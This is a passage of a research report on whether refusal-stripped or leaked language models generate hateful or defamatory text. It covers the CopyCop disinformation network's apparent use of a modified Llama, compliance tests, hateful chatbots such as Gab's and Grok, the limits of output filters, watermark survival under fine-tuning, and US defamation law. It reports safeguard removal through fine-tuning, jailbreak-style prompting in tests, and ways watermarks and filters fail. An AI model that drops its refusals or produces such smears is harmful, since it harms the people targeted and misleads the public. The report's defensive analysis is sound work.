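A model without refusals does not necessarily use abusive language. For *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) tested eight models with plain and disguised requests. The one modified model produced misinformation 80% of the time and other harmful content 74.5% of the time, the highest rates in the test. It produced toxic language only 10% of the time, less often than the unmodified Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google (20.9%) and GPT-5 from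 OpenAI (14.8%). The models came from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing refusals, but it fits the earlier evidence that a model can lose its refusals without becoming hateful.

The same test suggests that people who want to generate false news may not need a modified model. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with its safety training in place, produced misinformation 74.25% of the time, almost as often as the modified one.

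*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports the highest compliance rates, from a pilot study of terrorism by Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation Hadley directs. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Two of the models had been deliberately modified to remove their refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. Across all 27 models, compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. The requests concerned matters such as explosives and operational security, so these figures do not directly measure how often the models would write hateful text.

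Researchers have studied defamation much less. Neither Sokhansanj nor Lin and colleagues included a category for false accusations against real people, so their averages are weak evidence of how readily these models would write the story about Mr Pennefold.

### CopyCop

CopyCop is a network of websites that pose as local newspapers, fact-checkers and political parties. It is part of a Russian influence operation that other researchers call Storm-1516. The fullest account of its methods is *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) by Insikt Group, the research division of the security company Recorded Future. The report identified at least 200 new sites between January and September 2025, in addition to 94 aimed at Germany's election, for a total of about 300 that year.

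Insikt Group thinks it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs the sites. He has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Their main aim is to weaken Western support for Ukraine.

#### Rewritten news and invented scandals

Most of the network's output consists of real news stories that a language model has rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant. This gives each site the look of a working newspaper. The operators then use some of the sites to publish invented scandals about named people, which friendly social media accounts spread further. In 2025 these false stories included:

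- a faked video in which a teenager accused Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, of sexual abuse;
- an article claiming that Pashinyan had bought a French villa with aid money;
- an article under the name of a real Romanian journalist, with an invented quotation from a mayor, accusing Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, of embezzlement.

These are the network's clearest examples of defamatory content, but they probably did not originate with a language model. Insikt Group judges that the Moscow centre, and sometimes Dougan, prepared this targeted material. A model may still have helped with the wording. One supposed exclusive, about Russian plans for a large attack on Ukraine, ended with a chatbot's note describing its rewrite. That story accused no named politician of a crime, but it shows that the operators used the model on at least one of their invented stories.

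The invented stories also seem to have had most of the influence. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or received any mention on social media. The other 29 had republished rewritten news. Insikt Group reports that the targeted stories regularly spread across several platforms and have sometimes entered mainstream politics. The mass-produced articles helped disguise the sites, but there is little sign that many people read them.

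#### The evidence for a modified Llama

Evidence suggests that Dougan runs his own models. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased. He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to use in fine-tuning, and he mentioned a version of Llama that does not refuse requests. During a later interview with French media, a script visible on his screen used a program for running models locally. Insikt Group also found a login page for a chat interface on a server linked to him. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU helped pay for such servers.

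The evidence about the exact model is weaker. Leftover text in one published article gave January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ended. Insikt Group considered this close enough to the March 2023 cutoff of an eight-billion-weight Llama, and named two popular modified versions as likely candidates. But the cutoff dates that models output are often wrong, and popularity is a weak reason for choosing between candidates. The analysis also describes the same two versions as Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. It gives no evidence that TASS supplied the articles, or that Dougan ever completed his own fine-tuning.

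Running its own models protects the network from having an AI company notice its activity and close its accounts. It may also have made the articles worse. Some were published with the model's replies still attached, including statements that the instructions were unclear. Insikt Group suggests that removing the model's refusals damaged its ability to follow instructions. That is possible, but small models with their refusals intact make such mistakes too, and a careful editor would have caught these.

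It isn't clear how much the operators needed a model without refusals, since most models will rewrite a news story and many will give it a partisan slant. The operators may have cared more about controlling the model and avoiding a company's monitoring than about removing refusals.

#### Instructions left in French articles

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites with 2,385 articles that journalists wrote for mainstream French newspapers over the same period. They found traces of the model's instructions, or of its comments on them, in 238 of the network's articles (9%), spread across 50 of the 84 sites.

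One article included a checklist in which the model reported on ten instructions. They told it to rewrite a source article in French without naming other media, condemn the French and Ukrainian presidents, write favourably about Vladimir Putin, and not write about people who did not appear in the original. Whoever told it to leave out new people seems to have wanted slanted versions of existing stories rather than new accusations, which supports the distinction between the model's work and the invented scandals.

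Much of the resulting text is partisan without being defamatory. For example, one article turned a story about thefts of expensive bicycles into a complaint that Emmanuel Macron's government had harmed the economy by neglecting the problem. The criticism may be unfair, but it doesn't accuse Macron of a crime.

The article with the checklist also contained antisemitic conspiracy themes. According to the checklist, the source was about an alleged global network involving intelligence agencies, so the model may have taken these themes from the source rather than added them. Either way, a model apparently included them in a new article without refusing.

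Several measurements of the CopyCop articles are consistent with the checklist's instructions, though a single checklist cannot show how the operators produced the other 2,645 articles. On average, 11% of the sentences in a CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in a newspaper article. The CopyCop articles were also more negative, increasingly so towards the end. Nearly 10% of them shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles.

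The number of leftover traces is less certain, because Icard and colleagues used another language model to find them and did not check its accuracy against human labels. Some of the 42 cases they classed as stray English may not have come from a model. One example, an invitation to subscribe by email, could easily have come from the website's template.

#### The rewriting test

To investigate which model wrote the articles, Icard and colleagues used a test based on rewriting. When a language model rewrites a passage, it tends to change AI-written text less than human-written text, probably because AI-written text is already closer to what it would have written. The test measures how similar the two versions are:

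similarity = 1 − d / max(n₁, n₂).

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the rewrite, and n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two versions. If it takes 900 edits to turn an original of 2,000 characters into a rewrite of 1,800, the similarity is 1 − 900/2,000 = 0.55. A score of 1 means the model changed nothing.

The researchers had seven models rewrite the articles, using seven prompts, and averaged the scores. If a Llama model had written the CopyCop articles, Llama models should change them less than they change the newspaper articles.

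| Model doing the rewriting | Which articles it changed less |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | CopyCop |
| Two modified versions of Llama 3 | CopyCop |
| Mistral | CopyCop, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr, a model derived from Mistral | CopyCop |
| Gemma 2 | Newspapers |
| Qwen2 | No clear difference |

The result is consistent with Insikt Group's attribution to Llama, but it is at least as consistent with Mistral. Icard and colleagues suggest that the operators may have used both model families, or that the two produce text in similar styles.

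The test also doesn't separate whether an AI wrote the CopyCop articles from whether a Llama model did. People wrote all the newspaper articles, so a Llama model could pass just because it changes AI-written text less than human writing, whichever model produced that text. A stronger test would compare the CopyCop articles with versions of the same news rewritten by several known models. The difference between the CopyCop and newspaper articles was also small, explaining only about 2% of the variation in scores, although with some 5,000 articles it was statistically very clear.

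The ordinary Llama and the two modified versions all gave the same result, so the test cannot show that anyone had removed the model's refusals. The evidence that someone did still comes from Dougan's own remarks, the reporting about his servers and Insikt Group's inferences. Together they make it likely, but no one outside the network has examined the model itself.

### Chatbots that express hatred

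After the LLaMA leak, 4chan users mostly showed their far-right chatbots to one another. Siegel describes screenshots in which altered LLaMA models repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Other chatbots played caricatures of a Black woman and of a young left-wing activist, and some wrote scenes of extreme violence. The maker of one chatbot planned to add more dialect to strengthen its racial stereotype. Siegel warned that such bots might one day pose as real people in forums, but did not report any doing so. GPT-4chan, which did not use leaked weights, had already posed as a real person in a forum the year before.

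Lin and colleagues tested a more deliberate example, a public project that took an open-weight base model with only 410 million weights and fine-tuned it on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. The chatbot answered nearly all of 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred, and its replies scored about 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. Two models with safety training refused more than 90% of the same prompts. The test shows that even a very small model can produce hateful text, but it doesn't show how many people used this one.

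Some hateful chatbots are easier to reach because a company runs them as a service. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested ten chatbots in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. They collected about 1,800 responses to conversations involving antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Of the 180 responses from the chatbot run by Gab, a social network popular with the far right, 162 were high-risk, compared with about one in 30 from mainstream chatbots. The high-risk responses more often endorsed conspiracy theories than openly called for violence.

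Gab's chatbot is strong evidence that a company's choices can make a system hateful, but outside tests can't establish which choices did so. The company might have retrained a model or given an existing one instructions. The chatbot's users do not need to obtain any weights.

People can also get hateful text from unmodified published models. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tried this for *The Safety Divide*. Its researchers posed as malicious users and asked for antisemitic material, including arguments denying the Holocaust. They tested 17 models (Swindle, 2025, *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews*). None of the open models refused a prompt about Jewish influence over global finance, an old antisemitic theme (Jewish Insider, 2025).

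According to Jewish News' *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism*, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest of the open models, at 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma 3 scored lowest, at 57. The ADL also tested two closed models, which OpenAI keeps on its own servers. GPT-4o scored 94 and GPT-5 scored 75, lower than Phi-4. These scores measure how well the models' safety training resisted the ADL's prompts, and are not evidence about what happens after someone removes that training.

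Some of the most widely seen examples of AI-generated hate came from developers' own services, not from models modified by outsiders. In July 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot on X, praised Hitler and attached antisemitic phrases to a traditionally Jewish surname, according to Jewish Insider.

### The cases compared

In the table, "safety training" refers to the original model, before anyone changed it.

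| Case | Leaked or published | Safety training | Retrained | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Published | No | Yes | Hateful |
| LLaMA chatbots on 4chan, 2023 | Leaked | No | Altered, but the method is unknown | Hateful |
| Character.AI caricatures, 2023 | Neither; a company ran the model | Not established | Not by the users | Hateful |
| Chatbot trained on Hitler's writings | Published | No | Yes | Hateful |
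| CopyCop, 2025 | Published | Depends on which Llama version | Probably, by an earlier modifier | Slanted news, with some antisemitic themes; people probably prepared the defamatory stories |
| ADL tests, 2025 | Published | Yes | No | Hateful, in tests |
| Gab's chatbot, 2026 | A company runs the model | Not established | Not established | Hateful, in tests |

No case in the table involves a leaked model that had safety training, was later retrained, and produced text that was both hateful and defamatory. The leaked LLaMA had no safety training to remove. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 could follow instructions, but reports of that leak do not describe anyone using it to produce hateful or defamatory text.

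CopyCop comes closest to a case of a leaked model retrained to produce defamatory and hateful text. Its operators probably used a modified model, at least one of its AI-written articles contained antisemitic themes, and its sites published false accusations against named politicians. But the model's weights were published rather than leaked, and nobody has shown that the model wrote those accusations. CopyCop's entry for safety training is uncertain because Meta released Llama 3 as both a base model and a chat model.

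The lack of a complete case is weak evidence that none exists. Researchers could study CopyCop because it published thousands of articles and left the model's comments in some of them. Someone who used a modified model at home to write one false story about Mr Pennefold, and read it through before posting, would probably leave no sign that a model wrote it.

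## What output filters can and cannot stop

An output filter can run on the same machine as the model, at a company that runs the model for customers, or on the platform where somebody posts the text. People who run a private copy can leave out the filter on their own machine and don't need a company to run the model for them, so only the platform is left to filter what they post.

A platform's filter works on posts, so its result does not depend on whether a model's weights leaked, whether anyone removed the model's refusals, or whether the user typed the post by hand. Some text never passes through such a filter. CopyCop published its invented scandals on its own websites, and a social media post that spreads one of them may contain only a headline and a link.

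A company's filter is useful against people who want abusive text but can't or won't run a model themselves. However, a company that sells access to modified models on the promise that they refuse nothing has little reason to add a filter.

### From text to decision

Llama Guard 4 is Meta's open-weight filter with 12 billion weights. According to its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, it can check a user's request before a language model answers, the model's reply before the user sees it, or both. Checking the request stops harmful text before the model writes it. Checking the reply lets the model try to handle a risky request safely, and blocks the answer only if it is harmful. A platform could also run the filter on posts, although Meta trained it on conversations with AI models.

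The filter sorts harmful text into 14 categories, including hate and defamation. The defamation category covers replies that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person’s reputation".

Many filters calculate a raw number z for each category c and convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

s_c = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_c)).

The filter flags the text if any score reaches that category's threshold. Suppose a post gets raw values of 0.4 for hate and −2 for defamation, which convert to scores of 0.60 and 0.12. The filter flags the post as hateful if the threshold is 0.5 but lets it through if the threshold is 0.7. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes small filters that work this way, with a default threshold of 0.5. An operator can change each threshold without retraining the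 filter. A lower threshold catches more hateful posts but also flags more innocent ones. The operator must also decide what to do with flagged posts, such as block them, hide them or send them to a human moderator.

Llama Guard 4 is itself a language model, so it classifies content by generating the word "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories it assigns.

Speed is not much of an obstacle to filtering. One of the small filters that da Cruz Filho and colleagues built takes about 24 milliseconds per text on an ordinary processor, so a single machine could check a million posts in under seven hours.

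### How often general filters are right

Three measures describe a filter's accuracy. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69% on English replies, with a false-positive rate of 11%. For seven other languages, including French, Hindi and Thai, recall is 43% and the false-positive rate is 3%. These figures come from Meta's own test set and are averages across 13 categories, so recall for hate alone could be much higher or lower.

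*RealGuard*, a paper on a competing design, gives F1 scores for the last two versions of Llama Guard on harmful requests. The table shows four of the paper's six tests.

| Test | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) | Llama Guard 4 (12 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| HarmBench | 98.9% | 97.6% |
| WildGuard Test | 76.6% | 74.1% |
| ToxicChat | 54.0% | 51.2% |

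The scores near 100% mean less than they appear to because, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues point out, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful requests. A filter that flagged everything would score 100% on both. Both versions do much worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot that includes plenty of harmless ones. *RealGuard* (2026) also reports that the newer version scored lower than the older one on all six tests, whereas Meta reported that it scored higher in English. Meta tested replies rather than requests, which may explain the difference.

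### Detectors of hate speech on model-written text

Developers have mostly trained hate-speech detectors on posts written by people. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these detectors also work on text written by language models. The researchers gave six models simple prompts, half negative and half positive or neutral, about 34 groups defined by traits such as religion, race and disability. They prompted each model both normally and in ways that got round its refusals. After discarding refusals, they labelled the remaining 7,838 samples by hand as hateful (3,641) or not (4,197).

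They then ran eight detectors on the samples. The best was TweetHate, an open model trained on tweets, with a recall of 80.8% and a precision of 89.2%. OpenAI's Moderation service caught more of the hateful text, 89.6%, but its precision was lower, at 80.7%. The table gives F1 scores for three of the detectors, broken down by who or what wrote the text.

| Detector | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna | People |
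|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.949 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.909 | 0.632 |
| Google's Perspective | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.885 | 0.679 |

The Vicuna column is the most relevant to retrained models, because a group called LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA. All three detectors did better on Vicuna's text than on human posts. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that hateful text isn't harder to recognise when a retrained model writes it. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the human posts came from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube and were much more varied than replies to six kinds of prompt.

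The detectors scored low on GPT-4's text largely because of false alarms. More than half of its harmless samples contained swear words, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective classified only 46.3% of those harmless samples correctly. Shen and colleagues also found that many of the words that most affected the detectors' scores were names of groups, such as "gay" and "lesbian".

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with newer models and detectors. Two small recent OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, produced no hateful samples. An open Mistral model with seven billion weights produced 1,253 out of 1,836, the most of any model. The refusals of gpt-oss-20b held up in this study, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning.

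The detectors' overall results on the original samples were close to those in the first study. TweetHate again had the highest F1, 0.844, followed by OpenAI's older Moderation model and its successor at 0.838 each. The successor did best on a new set of samples, but that result is less convincing because the labels came from another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini. When the researchers checked 900 of those labels by hand, they disagreed with 12.4%, mostly because GPT-5-mini had labeled harmless text as hateful.

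The replication reports much lower scores on human posts than the original study, with Perspective at 0.484 instead of 0.679. Part of this drop is probably due to a difference in how the scores were calculated. Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 for hateful text and the F1 for harmless text, while the replication's overall figures match the F1 for hateful text alone, which tends to be lower when few samples are hateful and higher when most are. The same pattern appeared with the original model-written samples. Perspective's score fell from 0.715 to 0.593 on text from the model OPT, where about a quarter of the samples were hateful, and rose from 0.878 to 0.933 on text from GPT-3.5, where nearly three quarters were.

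Becker and colleagues also show that a detector's performance can depend heavily on its threshold. Some detectors scored about the same over a wide range of thresholds, while others did well only in a narrow one. The researchers used the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1, which makes the results look better than they would in practice, since a platform has to choose a threshold before it knows which texts are hateful. Even the best overall threshold can work badly for texts about one group. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one whose writer was happy to be gay. The original study's results did not show this problem, so Becker and colleagues attribute it to their own thresholds.

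Other filters make similar mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026) traces many of its false alarms to harmless or figurative uses of words such as "punish". It also finds that a substantial share of apparent errors came from doubtful labels in the tests, so no filter should be expected to match those labels perfectly.

All the results above are for text that nobody had altered to get past a detector, which Shen and colleagues describe as the best case.

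### Why most flags on a large platform can be wrong

Suppose that people post 1,000,000 messages on a platform and 1,000 of them are hateful. A detector catches 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 900 hateful posts and flags 9,990 innocent ones, so the share of its flags that are right is

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%.

In general, if a share b of posts is hateful, and the detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

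precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

Precision is low mainly because b, the share of posts that are hateful, is small. On a forum where one post in ten is hateful, about 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct on the larger platform, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is already optimistic. Based on the published precision and recall, TweetHate wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the harmless samples in HateBench, and OpenAI's Moderation about 19%. At TweetHate's rates, fewer than one in a hundred flags on the imaginary platform would be correct. Real posts would probably produce fewer false alarms, because every sample in HateBench was about a group that attracts abuse, and most posts on a platform are not. But the high precision in HateBench also depended on 46% of its samples being hateful.

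A detector with 8% precision is a poor basis for deleting posts automatically, but it can still save moderators a lot of work. They would read 10,890 posts instead of a million and find 900 of the 1,000 hateful ones. At 30 seconds a post, that would take about 91 hours instead of more than 8,300.

Running a second detector on the flagged posts would help further if its errors were independent of the first detector's. With the same accuracy, it would still flag 810 of the hateful posts but only about 100 of the innocent ones, raising precision to 89%. In practice the gain would be smaller. The same words often had the most effect on different detectors in HateBench, so if one detector misclassifies a post, another probably will too.

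### Why defamation is harder to filter

No filter can determine from the wording alone whether the sentence about Osric Pennefold and the raffle money is false. Meta warns in its model card that judging defamation may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where detecting defamation matters a lot.

Filters also tend to treat defamation as a lesser form of hate. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues put the two in one category because both attack an identifiable target. A filter could be fairly accurate on that category overall and still miss every politely worded accusation.

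#### A direct test

GermEval 2026, a competition for software that processes German, included a task on defamation. The organisers supplied 3,263 labelled tweets from a right-wing extremist network, of which 415 met the standard of three offences in the German criminal code: insult, defamation, and deliberately spreading a false and damaging claim. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) tested four open-weight models with various instructions and examples. In their best configurations, the models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminally relevant posts.

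The strongest of the four models, a version of Google's Gemma with 26 billion weights, caught 74% of the relevant posts with a precision of 44.5%. One post in eight in the collection was relevant, so the false-positive rate was about 13%. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using such models to choose which posts a person should read, and advise against letting them moderate alone.

GPT-5.5, a much bigger model, did far better when its instructions included more legal detail. Its F1 score, averaged over relevant and irrelevant posts, rose from 0.440 when the instructions only named the offences to 0.716 when the researchers split the decision into steps and added examples. A crude program that copied the label of the most similarly worded tweet scored 0.644, better than most runs of the smaller models. Gnadt and colleagues suspect that the tweets were so alike that shared vocabulary was often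 enough to label them correctly. The program would probably do worse on posts from elsewhere.

In *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) describe the system that won the task with a score of 0.830. They fine-tuned several models in different ways and had nine resulting versions vote on each tweet, expecting that dissimilar models would rarely make the same mistake. They also added 555 criminal tweets written by GPT-5.4 to the training data. The 0.830 is an average of the scores on criminal posts and on irrelevant ones, which are much easier to classify. If the system scored 0.95 on the irrelevant posts, its score on the criminal ones would be about 0.71.

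These results are better evidence about insults than about false accusations. The labels follow a series of yes-or-no decisions based only on the text. The sentence about Mr Pennefold passes the first two, because it concerns a living person and could lower his standing. The next decision is whether it makes a factual claim or expresses an opinion. It makes a factual claim, so the assessment stops there, because a court would need evidence from outside the text. The instructions that Gnadt and colleagues wrote from this scheme classify such a post as not criminally relevant. Only opinions go on to the later steps, which weigh abuse against free speech. A system could therefore get a perfect score on the task without recognising a false accusation of theft.

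#### Truth, lies and missing records

A filter might look for signs in the wording that the writer is lying. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested eight classifiers, from simple statistical methods to language models, on a set of deceptive and honest English texts. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 52%, about the same as guessing. Better lie detection would still miss people who sincerely repeat a falsehood. It might also fail on model-written accusations, since their wording may lack any traces a human liar leaves.

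General filters do poorly even with false claims that have already been identified. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested three generations of Llama Guard on 669,280 prompts built on false claims. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language. The rates in other languages often exceeded 30% to 50%, but many prompts were still marked safe. This is unsurprising because Meta's list of categories has no general one for misinformation, so a "safe" verdict is little evidence that a text is true.

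A more elaborate filter could search for evidence. That would help with an old rumour about a famous politician, which fact-checkers may already have examined, but not with a new accusation. A search for Mr Pennefold and the raffle would find nothing whether or not he took the money. Searching could even make things worse, because a network like CopyCop can publish the same invented story on several sites that look like local newspapers, and a program that looked for matching reports might count them as confirmation.

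The remaining option is to block damaging claims about named people whether or not they are true. Suppose people post 900 true accusations and 100 false ones. If a filter cannot tell them apart and blocks 80% of each, it removes 720 true accusations and 80 false ones. Changing the threshold changes how many posts the filter blocks, but nine in ten of the blocked posts will still be true.

A filter that blocked every damaging claim would also block comedy and true accusations that are worth making public. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of whether filters can follow detailed policies, lists borderline cases such as a harsh restaurant review based on real visits, an employee's account of a bad workplace, a disclosure of corporate misconduct and a comic mock press release about a politician's scandal.

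If Mr Pennefold complains, he can send the platform the club's accounts, and a moderator can compare them with the post. Once somebody has established that the claim is false, software can search for close copies of it. This is slower than filtering, and the village may have read the post by then, but the decision rests on evidence about the raffle money rather than on the text alone.

### Detecting that a machine wrote the text

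Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be a bad filter for hate or defamation, because people can write both without AI, and many people use AI to write true and harmless posts. Such a detector could still help expose a large operation that passes off machine output as the work of many people.

Existing detectors look for statistical patterns in wording, as the rewriting test in the CopyCop study did. The difference that test found can reveal a tendency across thousands of articles but is far too small to determine who wrote any one of them. Texts that people and models wrote together are even harder to classify. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes a set of text forensics competitions whose AI-detection task focuses on mixed and disguised authorship, and which include a new task on how well watermarks survive.

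#### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words so that a program can recognise its output later. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text uses favoured tokens about half the time. If g of the T tokens in a passage are favoured, the detector calculates

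z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4),

which is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the expected count. In a passage of 200 tokens, 130 favoured ones give a z of about 4.2. Ordinary text would do that less than once in 50,000 passages. The same proportion in a post of 20 tokens gives a z of only 1.3, and ordinary text would reach that about one time in eight. A single short post is therefore weak evidence, though an investigator could combine many posts from one account.

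A company that runs its own model can add the bias in the software that selects each token. People who download the weights run their own software, so the developer has to train the bias into the weights. Every copy then carries the same pattern, so it can identify the model but not the person using it, unlike the mark in Mistral's leaked customer copy.

#### What survives retraining

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested how well such watermarks survive the changes users commonly make to a model. Quantising (rounding the weights) did them little harm, but the paper concludes that existing watermarks are not durable across common modifications in general.

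*OpenMarkX* (2025) found that watermarks remained reliable after either quantising or pruning, which removes less important weights. They became less reliable when the researchers merged the model with another or fine-tuned it. The table shows how much watermarked text the detectors recognised after the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights on mathematics. The detectors wrongly flagged 1% of unwatermarked text.

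| Training steps | The paper's own watermark | Best of the earlier watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 43% | 22% |
| 1,500 | 17% | 8% |

The new method is clearly better than the earlier ones, but it still misses most of the model's text after a fairly ordinary amount of fine-tuning. It also has the base-rate problem. If 1,000 posts in a million came from the model after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning, the detector would find 170 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

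A watermark can also fade unevenly. *OpenStamp* (2026), which proposes another way to mark open weights, notes that after instruction training the pattern can weaken in replies to instructions but stay strong in general text. That is a serious weakness here because a model asked to write up an accusation is replying to an instruction.

Retraining that only removes refusals might leave more of a watermark intact. In one experiment, six updates to Llama 2's weights removed most of its refusals, far fewer than the 300 steps in the table. This is only a guess, because the two figures come from different models and training data. Anyone who wanted to avoid a watermark could also train for longer or start with one of the many open models that never had one.

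## Whether a developer is liable for what a modified copy writes

Under current US law, a model's developer is probably not liable when someone uses a modified copy to write a false accusation. No American court appears to have ruled on this question. The main AI defamation suits concern systems the defendants ran themselves, so a lawyer would have to argue from the general rules on defamation, negligence and defective products.

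Suppose a chemistry teacher named Ysolde Tarrowby has no criminal record. A man with a grudge against her runs a modified model at home and has it write a short news item saying she was convicted of theft. He then posts it in an online group for parents at her school.

### The claim against the person who posted it

To win a defamation suit in the US, Ms Tarrowby would generally have to prove that:

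- the statement is false, which court records should settle more easily than the gardening club's accounts would settle the accusation against Mr Pennefold;
- it identifies her, as it does by giving her name and school;
- the defendant published it, which in defamation law means communicating it to anyone other than her;
- the defendant was at fault;
- it harmed her, although many states presume harm from a false accusation of serious crime.

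If Ms Tarrowby is a public official or public figure, she must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. Courts disagree about whether a public-school teacher is a public official, so suppose that she works at a private school.

The man with the grudge made up the conviction, so he is at fault by either standard, and using a model is no defence. His position would be better if he had asked the model about her in good faith and the conviction had been the model's error. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) points out that people who trust a model's answer may escape liability for repeating it, especially if it concerns a public figure. A clear warning that the model makes mistakes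 would weaken that excuse. Even without a warning, it is probably negligent to tell a school's parents that a teacher who is a private figure has a conviction without checking first.

Ms Tarrowby has a strong legal claim against him, but it may be worth little because he may be anonymous or have no money. In that case, she would look for somebody else to sue.

### The leaker, the modifier and the host

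If someone leaked the weights, they may have broken a contract with the developer, but they did not defame Ms Tarrowby, because the file they passed on was a set of numbers that contained no statement about her.

Someone who removed the model's refusals for general use has not communicated anything about her either. The case is much stronger against someone who trained a copy to repeat the accusation and gave it to people who would ask about her, because that person knew of the specific falsehood and meant others to see it.

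Henderson and colleagues think that some people who retrain a model for abuse in general could be liable for assisting a crime, and mention GPT-4chan as an example of such retraining. But a plaintiff or prosecutor would have to prove what the modifier knew or intended. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled that knowing ISIS used their services was not enough to make social media companies liable for a terrorist attack.

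A host that only stores the modified weights is not storing the accusation. A host that runs the model sends the accusation to its customer, but a customer who invented the lie is not deceived by reading it. The platform that carries the parents' group shows the accusation to people who may believe it, but Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content, almost certainly applies.

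### Whether the developer published the accusation

When a company's chatbot tells a user something false about another person, the company has arguably published that claim to the user. The text came from the company's computers, and Henderson and colleagues expect courts to treat the design of the system as the company's own act. They are discussing a company that runs the model, as opposed to "open-source software being passed around by individuals".

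The original model's developer sends nothing to the user of a modified copy. It never sees the prompt and may not know that the copy exists. The last thing it did was store or release the weights, before anyone had written anything about Ms Tarrowby.

Liability also depends on what the user asked for. Henderson and colleagues compare a user who asks what crimes a named man has committed with one who asks for a story about a robbery by that man. The first user may take the reply as fact, but the second knows it is fiction, so there is no false claim until that user passes it off as true. The man with the grudge did roughly what the second user did, which would weaken a lawsuit even against a company that ran the model for him.

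Ms Tarrowby would have a better argument if the man had asked an honest question. The false claim of a conviction would then come from the model, and perhaps from weaknesses in the developer's original training unrelated to the missing refusals. She would still have to show that the developer communicated the claim and was at fault.

A company may not be at fault just because it knows that models make mistakes. According to Henderson and colleagues, it is more likely to be liable if it knows that its system regularly produces a particular false statement and does nothing. This test is poorly suited to published weights, because even if Ms Tarrowby told the developer about the false conviction, the developer could not correct the copy on the man's computer.

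### The AI defamation cases

#### Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI won the best-known American case. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and it wrongly told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports that OpenAI argued early on that ChatGPT was a tool and not a publisher. The judge let the case continue without explaining why.

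On 19 May 2025 she gave judgment for OpenAI on three separate grounds, which Eric Goldman's blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen the warnings, knew that ChatGPT invented things, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.
- Walters had not proved fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and the judge held that releasing a model known to make mistakes is not negligent in itself. She also found that he was a public figure and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice.
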